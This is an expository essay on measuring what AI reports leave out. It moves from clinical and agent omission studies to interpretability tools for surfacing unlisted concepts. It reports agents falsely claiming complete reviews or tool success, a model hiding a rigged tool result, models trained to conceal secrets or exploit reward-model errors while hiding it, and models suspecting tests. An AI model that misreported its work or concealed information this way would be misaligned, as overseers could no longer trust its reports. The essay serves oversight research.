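To find false claims, a checker can split a text into statements and test each one. A missing fact gives her nothing to test, so she has to know from another source that it belonged there. This may partly explain why omission gets so little attention. *Dont ignore omissions!* (Reiter, February 2026) describes a quick search of the 2025 papers from ACL and EMNLP, two large conferences on language processing. At ACL, "hallucination" (untrue generated text) got 96 hits and "omission" got none. At EMNLP the counts were 64 and 1. A keyword search would miss papers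 that call the problem "coverage" or "completeness", so the real imbalance is probably smaller. In an archive of papers up to early 2024, the ratio was about five to one.

Omissions can matter more than inventions. Reiter cites a study by Wu and colleagues (2025) of AI recommendations for 100 real medical cases. In 23% of the cases the models gave responses that could cause serious harm, and 76% of these were omissions.

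He also explains where a list can come from. In translation, the source text can serve as the list, because everything in it should reach the reader. A summary should leave out most of its source, so someone who knows the subject has to decide which parts are essential.

In medicine, clinicians can decide what a note must include. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, a peer-reviewed article, classified the errors in AI-written clinical notes and assessed how much harm they could do. Clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from experiments with 18 configurations. Asgari and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. Only content from the consultation could count as missing, and the clinicians judged which parts of it a note needed.

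*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports a figure that looks much worse. Reviewers compared summaries of 100 visits with the original doctors' notes and found that 47% of the summaries by GPT-4, now an old model, left out clinically relevant information, although individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. The two results may be closer than they look, because the first is a rate for sentences and the second is a rate for whole summaries. If a note should contain 18 items and a model omits each one independently with a probability of 3.45%, about 47% of its notes will lack at least one item.

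Clinicians' time is expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tests such judges on clinical notes with 293 built-in omissions, measuring how often a judge scores a note with an omission below an otherwise identical complete note. The judges were better at confirming what was there than at noticing what was missing. Having the judge list the facts helped, but this method can miss inventions, because an invented fact does not reduce a note's coverage of the real ones. One judge whose prompt concentrated on omissions scored only 0.754 at telling notes with inventions from clean ones, where 0.5 is chance. Another prompt scored 0.978, but needed calibrating for each new use.

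### Files that agents did not open

An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a command that opens a file. Agents are convenient for testing omission because the software that runs them logs every call, so researchers can compare an agent's report with the log.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents five review tasks: auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing a company's infrastructure code, deciding whether a payments service was ready for release, vetting 240 mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's work from 519 documents. The prompts also asked the agents to say how they had scoped the review.

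Before running any agent, the experimenters fixed two lists. One contained the files in each task, which numbered from 100 to 519. The other contained 15 defects they had planted, with every line an agent would need to see to identify each one. They checked that a model given only the relevant files reported each defect, that it stopped reporting the defect once they removed it, and that it needed all of those files to find it.

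A file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the output of the agent's tools. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). Each of the twelve models ran each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three tasks involving code. Every task fitted within the context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of the eight proprietary models, so lack of room doesn't explain the files they left unread.

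Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged how each incomplete review described its own coverage, using the agent's final reply, any saved report and the measured list of opened files. The agent admitted the gap in 19.6% of incomplete runs, said nothing about it in 27.5%, and claimed a complete review in 52.8%. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of incomplete runs, ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The judge assessed every incomplete run eight times and gave the same verdict each time for 91.1% of them, so it was consistent, though its verdicts could still be wrong.

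Some of the false claims were blatant. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. Others resembled the half-truths that the US Supreme Court distinguished from pure omissions. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had not opened 85 of them.

Leaving out a defect in a file the agent never opened is not an omission as defined here, because the agent didn't know about the defect. Failing to report that files went unread is an omission, because the agent knew this from the record of its own tool calls and the prompt required it by asking about scope.

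Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many of them were working on the proofs, where the defects were hard to spot. But their readers knew that the review was incomplete.

These rates don't describe ordinary office work. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and made them demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour.

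### Failures and unfinished tasks

A list can also be a single event. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, wrote 100 tasks in which a tool has already failed. For example, a user wants a summary of an attachment, and the tool's output shows that the attachment is missing. The model sees the request and the failed output. The evaluator also has a description of the evidence a real success would require, a feasible next step, and the help still possible. A claim is unsupported if it needs evidence the model never received.

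Six models answered each task twice under three sets of instructions, which gave 3,600 responses for people to score:

| | Ordinary instructions | Told to be open about limits | Four required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Invented detail | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful response | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The four fields were status, evidence, limitation and next action. They gave the failure its own heading, where a blank would be obvious, rather than leaving it as something a good report ought to mention. This is probably useful to an overseer who knows what to put in the form. However, Zhu and colleagues changed the wording, rules and layout all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these helped. It also included no tasks where the tool worked, so it can't show whether the form makes models report limitations that don't exist. The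 scorers could recognise the form by its layout, and the paper reports no check of whether two scorers would agree.

The average for ordinary instructions also covers a wide range of results. Among the first three models tested, the rate of false success reached 85.0% when the prompt forced a choice but was close to zero on neutral prompts, so a different mix of tasks would have produced a very different average.

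Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested a reporting duty that recurs throughout a task. They scripted 12 conversations about scheduling and customer support and froze each at several checkpoints. In one conversation, the agent has to move a meeting and then notify the participants. Before reading the model's reply, a program used the script to determine whether a report was due and which of four stages, from "needs information" to "completed", it should name.

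Nine models were tested on three versions of the duty, using the same frozen conversations. When they only had to end their final reply with a completion marker, they did so 99.0% of the time. When they had to end each reply based on a tool's result with a sentence about whether the task was complete, they succeeded 43.7% of the time. When they had to use a machine-readable tag naming the stage, they succeeded 57.4% of the time.

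The last two figures are averages over every checkpoint where a report was due, including the final one, where the models scored 100.0% and 97.8%. At the earlier checkpoints, they supplied a correct tag only 43.7% of the time, and the averages imply about 25% for the sentence. The models could evidently produce both kinds of report, but often didn't while work remained.

In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues put the correct stage into the prompt, and the gap between mid-task and final reports barely narrowed. Not knowing the stage therefore explains little of the gap. A model can omit an item that its instructions require and a program can check, even when the prompt gives it the answer.

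Some of the failures were tool calls rather than written replies that left out the tag. At the two checkpoints where the next action was available or pending, seven models replied without the tag 25.4% of the time and called another tool 48.1% of the time. The instructions required a tag when the model replied in words and forbade one when it called a tool. Wang and colleagues count a tool call as a failure because the model was supposed to stop and reply at that point in their script. Counting only written replies without the tag would give fewer failures.

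### How the rate depends on the list

In all three agent studies, the experimenters decided what a full report contains before they read any reports. They knew the files, the failed tool or the stage because they had put them there. The clinical study comes close, since the consultation was fixed, although clinicians judged what mattered in it. Fixing the content in advance makes the rates measurable but also limits what they mean.

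Suppose a report covers nine of ten listed items. Its omission rate is 1/10, or 10%. Now suppose that five further items mattered and the report mentions none of them. It has left out six of fifteen items, or 40%. In general, if a report omits m of n listed items and all of u unlisted ones, the full rate is

(m + u) / (n + u).

The test gives m and n, but not u. If 90 unlisted items mattered and the report missed them all, the true omission rate would be 91%, but the test would still show 10%. Expanding the list with 90 trivial items that every report mentions would lower the measured rate to 1%.

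An incomplete list can also rank two reports in the wrong order:

| | Listed items covered (of 10) | Unlisted items covered (of 5) | Omission rate on the list | Omission rate on all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 9 | 0 | 10% | 40% |
| Report B | 8 | 5 | 20% | 13% |

A developer who used the ten-item test to choose between two models would choose the one that wrote report A. Using the test as a training reward would push models towards reports like A, much as a penalty for omitting listed items would.

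Published studies also show that the share of reviews counted as complete depends on whether files or lines are checked. Smyth and colleagues counted a review as complete if the agent had seen at least one line from every file, and 32.1% of runs passed. Only 19.3% of the same runs covered every unique line.

A much finer list gives a much higher rate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final messages with every action in their logs. Across 5,115 real sessions, the messages mentioned on average about one action in eleven, so they omitted about 91%. Much of this follows from the choice of list. The final messages contained 20,641 claims, each of which could match at most one of the 355,942 logged actions. Even if every claim had matched a different action, about 94% of the actions would have gone unmentioned. (The study's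 figure is slightly lower because it averages over sessions, so short ones count as much as long ones.)

Few developers want to read about every file an agent opened. The share of actions mentioned also didn't depend on whether the session later needed human correction, which suggests that this share is a poor measure of whether the developer missed anything she needed.

The rules for scoring each item also matter. Wang and colleagues also tried stage tags in an existing test of telecom customer service. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, scored 0% at every stage because it wrapped its replies in a data format that the scoring program rejected. With the wrapper removed, its tags were correct at 100.0% of mid-task checkpoints but only 48.1% of those after completion. An overseer reading the messages herself would care about the scores without the wrapper, but a program that depends on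 the exact format could not have used any of the replies.

Even with the list and the scoring fixed, the choice of denominator can change the conclusion. In a further experiment, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, helpers that read part of the material. Requiring them raised the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading from 80.7% to 93.8%. But it cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, so the number of misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183. Requiring subagents therefore made incomplete reviews less likely to disclose their gaps, but it also made users less likely to receive a misleading review.

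### Defects that only the experimenter had listed

The planted defects come closest to the water team's problem. One task's prompt asked for a one-page brief on a billing service's security and its most significant risks. The service stored full card numbers, a defect that was on the experimenters' list but not on the user's, and the prompt did not mention it.

When all the evidence for a defect had appeared in an agent's tool output, its report mentioned the defect 83.2% of the time. This is encouraging because agents often volunteer a specific problem that nobody has named. The remaining 16.8% aren't necessarily omissions in the strict sense, since an agent can see the evidence without recognising the problem. Some agents that approved a faulty proof had restated the bad step in its correct form, apparently without noticing the difference.

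But exposed card numbers clearly fall under a request about security, whereas lead did not fall under any of the water team's three questions. In a closer test, experimenters would ask an agent a few narrow questions and plant an important fact that answers none of them. They could then measure how often the agent mentions that fact anyway, and how many unimportant facts it also mentions.

Another approach uses no fixed list. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a checking model an agent's full work record and the agent's message to the user. The checker must list "key results in the record the user needed but the message leaves out". This could catch the omission of a lead forecast that nobody had planted, as long as the forecast was in the record. But the method relies on the checker's judgment of what the user needed, so it can miss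 the same things as a grader enforcing a clause about "anything else important". It also can't find information the agent had but never wrote down, because that would require tools that read a model's internal states.

Planting a fact has a similar limit, because the experimenter can plant only facts she has thought of. If she has never thought of pipe scale, a water model that has information about it but leaves it out of its report can pass her test with an omission rate of zero.

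## Ways to find what the list leaves out

Several methods can find items that nobody had in mind. Some need a template or a question from the overseer, while others need only access to the model's internal states. Two recent methods also try to give her concepts she doesn't have yet.

### Guide words

Chemical engineers use hazard and operability studies, which the British company ICI developed in the 1960s, to identify what could go wrong in a plant. A team goes through the plant one section at a time and lists parameters such as flow, pressure, temperature and composition. It then combines each parameter with a fixed set of guide words: no, more, less, reverse, part of, as well as, and other than. For each combination that makes sense, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and what protection the plant already has.

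Pairing "reverse" with "flow", for example, prompts the team to consider whether dirty water could run back from a building into the main when the pressure drops, which they might otherwise have missed. Seven guide words and six parameters give 42 combinations for each section, and the team can tick them off one by one. This makes the routine a good way to catch things people know about but fail to think of, as happened to the mechanics with their fault tree.

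The routine is less helpful if the parameter is missing. In Washington, the scale dissolved because the water had become less oxidising. If a team had listed oxidising strength as a parameter, the word "less" would have led them to the problem at once, but they would probably have listed it only if they already thought it mattered to the pipes. The routine also looks for departures from the intended design, and the weaker oxidiser was part of that design. Combining "as well as" with "composition" might have led someone to ask what else could get into the water, but the answer would have depended on what the people in the room thought of, as it does with an "anything else" entry.

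Teams usually consider one departure at a time, so they can also miss dangers that arise only when two happen together. Checking every pair among the 42 combinations would add 861 questions per section.

An overseer could instead have the model fill in the table. A water model that had predicted the release of lead would then have to write something under "composition: as well as", and writing "nothing" would be a false statement about a listed item.

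### Questions about internal states

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations, which can contain information that never appears in its output. An activation oracle is a second language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes an oracle made by further training a copy of the model it will examine. An auditor runs the original model on a prompt and records its activations at one layer (one stage of its processing). She then writes a question for the oracle, with a placeholder for each recorded activation. As the oracle processes the question, a program adds each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.

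The oracle learns from about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the instructions a model received, answering yes/no questions about a text (such as whether a review is positive), and predicting up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) before or after a passage. The developers know the right answers because they have the texts.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether oracles can find information that no text contains, using models trained to conceal information. The models came from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever using it. Another gave advice suited to a user of one gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. A third followed instructions in an encoded string and never revealed them.

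The oracle identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that examines internal states. For the encoded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. Simpler methods also worked well. Cywiński and colleagues extracted secrets by having the models complete the user's side of the conversation, starting from words like "Yes, it's:". The oracle matched or beat the best method of this sort on two of the three secrets, without access to the output that method produces.

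The experimenters in each of these tests knew what kind of secret to ask for, which the water team does not. A broad question may still help. Karvonen and colleagues also tested models trained to give bad advice in one area, such as risky finance. They subtracted the original model's activations from the retrained model's, gave the oracle the difference, and asked it to describe what was happening in the text. An auditing agent that read the answers could typically identify the area of bad advice, about as well as it could with a specialised tool.

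Much of the result probably came from the subtraction, which removed what the two models had in common. The water team could similarly subtract the model's activations for the old disinfectant from those for the new one, then ask what had changed. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the answer might well be about the price.

Oracles also answer when they have little evidence. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracle often makes mistakes, and they did not train it to express uncertainty. If the team asks whether the model expects a lead release, a "yes" may come more from the question than from the activations.

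### Blind spots from training

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on a model's activations can make it work less well on that model. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained oracles on activations from the original model and from the secret-keeping copies, using the same tasks.

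| Oracle trained on activations from | Found the exact word | Found the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for copies that gave hints and had trained only on the word game. Every oracle did worse on copies that had learned to refuse questions about the secret, and the differences were smaller. The 94% is far above the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues reported for a similar game, but the models holding the secret in their study were built on a different base model, and 90% of those models' training data was ordinary conversation.

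An oracle failed to name its own model's secret word, but a simple classifier could identify the word from the oracle's activations much more often than chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the effect of the oracle's training from a group of its middle layers, the word became more probable in its answers again. The information was therefore present in the oracle's activations but was lost before the reply.

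They do not identify exactly how this happens. Perhaps the secret was present in every training example, whatever the right answer was, so the oracle learned to ignore it. If so, the water team faces the same risk, because the scale in the old pipes would also be in the background of every forecast.

Bersia and Gaintseva also tested copies with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon". An oracle trained on the "leaf" copy gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. An overseer might therefore do better with several oracles trained on different models than with one specialist. But the experiments cover one model and five words, so nobody knows how common such blind spots are.

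### Descriptions without a question

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a question. One additional copy of the model under study, the verbalizer, turns activations into text, and a second, the reconstructor, turns the text back into activations.

1. A program records an activation h while the original model processes one token of a text.
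2. The verbalizer receives h and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor sees only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that bring ĥ close to h, while the reconstructor learns to make better estimates from them.

The reconstruction score is

score = 1 − (average squared distance between h and ĥ) / (average squared distance between h and the mean activation).

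A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean activation scores 0. Verbalizers that start without preparation write nonsense, so both copies first learn from summaries in which another model guesses what a model reading the text would be thinking about. This preparation gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions can reveal things that nobody would have asked about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before any obvious clue in the text. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

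In another case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to report results accurately, but it gave 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer, and a separate technique for tracing influences inside the model supported this account.

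For a more systematic test, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a deliberately implanted motive. The model had been trained on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper on reward models, the systems that score a model's replies in training. The paper listed 52 things that reward models supposedly favour by mistake, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting these errors.

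In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12–15% of audits when they had the autoencoder. Without it, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other tools for examining internal states. This is an improvement, but at least 85% of audits with the autoencoder still failed. The autoencoder mainly helped agents connect odd behaviours to the motive, and did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

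The method can also show that a model suspects it is being tested, even if it never writes this down. Anthropic reports signs of this suspicion in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the measure fell when they made test prompts more realistic. They warn that the measure doesn't give the probability the model assigns to being tested.

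An overseer doesn't have to ask a question, but she does have to choose which tokens and layers to examine. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript. In a test about blackmail, suspicion appeared more often in the model's own text than in the sampled descriptions, apparently because the sample missed the relevant passage. In the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, an autoencoder trained on a layer near the middle of the model produced mentions of reward models, but one trained on a later layer did not. The water team could likewise miss the forecast about scale by looking at the wrong layer or the wrong word.

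### What a good score leaves open

A description can have a high reconstruction score and still be incomplete. Suppose an activation combines three independent quantities, for pathogens, by-products and scale, which account for 60%, 39% and 1% of its variation. A description that gives the first two exactly and omits the scale scores 0.99. Like entropy, the score depends on how much each quantity varies, not on its consequences for people. At a real score of 0.8, a fifth of the variation is unexplained, and the score doesn't show what that fifth contains.

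A model may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention hidden triggers, which are phrases that change a model's behavior. A model may be unable to describe its trigger even when other techniques can detect it. The researchers don't know how much this limits their method.

The score could also be high because the two copies had developed a private code. To test this, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text. Removing contradictory claims lowered the score much more. Some drop is expected because removing claims deletes information, but it also means the reconstructor was getting information from claims that a human reader would find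 contradictory.

A bigger problem is that many of the claims are false. For instance, descriptions of a text on Korean history included a source that doesn't appear in the text. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Deleting a true claim usually made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims were true.

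Later experiments on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, tested how much the result depends on the summaries used at the start. In one, the researchers ended every summary with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage. Training removed it within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space and gave the reconstructor no information. In another, they asked for summaries that were deliberately false. A separate model then judged whether the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions were true of the text, with partial credit:

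| Starting summaries | Stage | Reconstruction score | Claims judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Before main training | 0.61 | 21% |
| Ordinary | After main training | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | Before main training | 0.33 | 0.08% |
| Deliberately false | After main training | 0.68 | 0.7% |

An autoencoder whose claims were almost all false scored nearly as well as the ordinary one. The ordinary autoencoder's claims became less truthful as its score rose.

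There are at least two possible explanations. The descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when everything else was wrong, and this may account for much of the score. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, the one about the last word, reached 0.67. The false claims may also vary with the text in a regular way. If the verbalizer always writes "book" when the text is an advertisement, the reconstructor can learn to read "book" as "advertisement", while a person would take it literally. This is the problem of the translator with its own dictionary, except that here the verbalizer and the reconstructor learn the dictionary together.

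The experiments used a small model and little training data, so they don't show that larger autoencoders are this unreliable. For the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder, 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details were true, and the reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61. But these claims can be checked only because there is a text to compare them with. If a description mentions a forecast about lead, there is no such text, so the water team should treat the mention as a reason to test the pipes.

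### Training a new word

Oracles and autoencoders use existing words, which may not fit the model's categories when there is an ontology mismatch. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add a new word instead in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A model represents each word in its vocabulary by a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers give the new word its own embedding and train only that, so the rest of the model stays the same.

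Suppose the new word is "blick". Each training example contains a question followed by "Give me a blick answer", a reply that shows the intended concept, and an ordinary reply for contrast. The researchers did this for seven simple concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and one-sentence replies, using a small model, Gemma-3-4B-IT. On average, the new word closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples.

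The model could then explain the new word, even though none of the examples defined it. It described the word for wrong answers as meaning "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". The researchers tested such explanations by putting them in the prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. Longer explanations, which another model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83% of the gap, compared with 39% for the best single-word synonyms.

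Gemma suggested one strange synonym, "lack", for the word that meant a one-sentence reply. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the training examples' average of 1.2. The word also shortened replies from a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words "machine-only synonyms" because models treat them as equivalent and people don't.

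The test shows only that an explanation works on a model. If an explanation said that a danger involved "lack", an overseer would think of a shortage, but the explanation could still pass. She would need another test, in which people read the explanation and try to sort new cases as the model does.

Somebody also has to supply examples of the concept, but does not have to understand it. One new word stood for replies to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than a reference reply, and a program chose the examples by calculating the probabilities. The model produced such replies 67% of the time when the prompt used the new word, compared with 28% when the researchers put five examples in the prompt instead. For the water team, a program could collect the cases in which the model predicts trouble and train a word for what they have in common. But the program needs a way to measure trouble,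 and if it checks only pathogens, by-products and cost, it will miss cases where lead is the only problem.

### Concepts that do not fit together

*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo et al., 2026) proposes a way to detect that a concept is missing. Its example is a traveller who believes that the Earth is flat and navigates by her distances from the North and South Poles. Normally, getting closer to one pole takes her farther from the other. But if she goes underground, both distances shrink, because she is now moving on a smaller sphere. Her two concepts seem to contradict each other until she adds a third, depth.

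In the formal version, r and l are two known concepts, and j is a direction that a program has found in a model's activations without any human labels. Z_rl is the similarity between the two known concepts, and S_rj and S_lj are their similarities to the new direction. All three lie between −1 and 1. The three are "frustrated" if

sign(Z_rl) ≠ sign(S_rj × S_lj).

The strength of the frustration is the size of the product S_rj × S_lj, for whichever frustrated direction makes it largest.

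Two of the water team's items, pathogens and disinfection by-products, illustrate this (the numbers are invented). A larger dose of disinfectant kills more pathogens but produces more by-products, so the two tend to move in opposite directions, with a similarity of −0.4. Organic matter in the water uses up disinfectant, which lets pathogens survive, and reacts with it to form by-products. If organic matter's similarities to pathogens and by-products are 0.5 and 0.6, they multiply to +0.30. The sign of this result differs from that of −0.4, so the team has reason to look for a missing concept.

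The similarities depend on a task, such as predicting whether the water is acceptable. Parisini and colleagues train a classifier on the task and give more weight to directions in the activations that strongly affect the classifier's borderline predictions. In 50 simulations of each kind of Earth, frustration was higher on the round Earth by this measure, while ordinary geometric similarity showed no clear difference.

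The researchers also tried it on real data. For detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the missing one was the intensity of the sentiment. For telling photographs of gulls from terns, the known concepts were white upper parts and a gull-like shape, and the missing one was a solid wing pattern. Frustration fell in both tests when the researchers added the third concept to the model. The evidence is fairly weak, with a p-value just under 0.05 in each test. The researchers had also chosen the missing concepts beforehand, knowing these would produce frustration. An overseer who gets a high score learns that some direction doesn't fit, but still has to work out what it represents.

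The method could also miss lead. A weaker oxidiser produces fewer by-products, may leave more pathogens alive and releases more lead, so lead rises with pathogens and falls with by-products. If lead's similarity is 0.5 with pathogens and −0.6 with by-products, the product is −0.30, which has the same sign as the −0.4 between pathogens and by-products. Lead fits the existing pattern, so there is no frustration to detect. And if the people who labelled water as acceptable never considered lead, the classifier is unlikely to give it much weight.

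### Choosing from what turns up

These methods can produce far more candidates than anyone could add to a list. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so applying it to a 10,000-token transcript gives about 5 million tokens of description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest having AI agents search and summarise the output, but an agent has to be told what to look for. To measure whether models suspected a test, the researchers had to write instructions that separated descriptions of a test from those that merely mentioned a task's format. Two of them graded 186 descriptions by hand to check the automated grader, which agreed with them 97% of the time. They could do this because they already knew they were looking for suspicion of being tested.

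The water team would have to sort the descriptions without knowing what it was looking for. Suppose they include dissolved scale, rubber seals, the year of the last price rise and an unnamed direction. The team would probably pick out the scale if its description also included lead. To judge the unnamed direction, the team would first need to know its consequences, and might have to pay for experiments to find them. The team could ask the model to choose, but would then depend on the model's judgment of what matters. Rewarding new items would produce more candidates to sort.

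Someone therefore has to decide that lead belongs on the list and write an item for it. Otherwise, the model can leave lead out of its next report without a penalty, even if lead has already appeared in a description of the model's activations.
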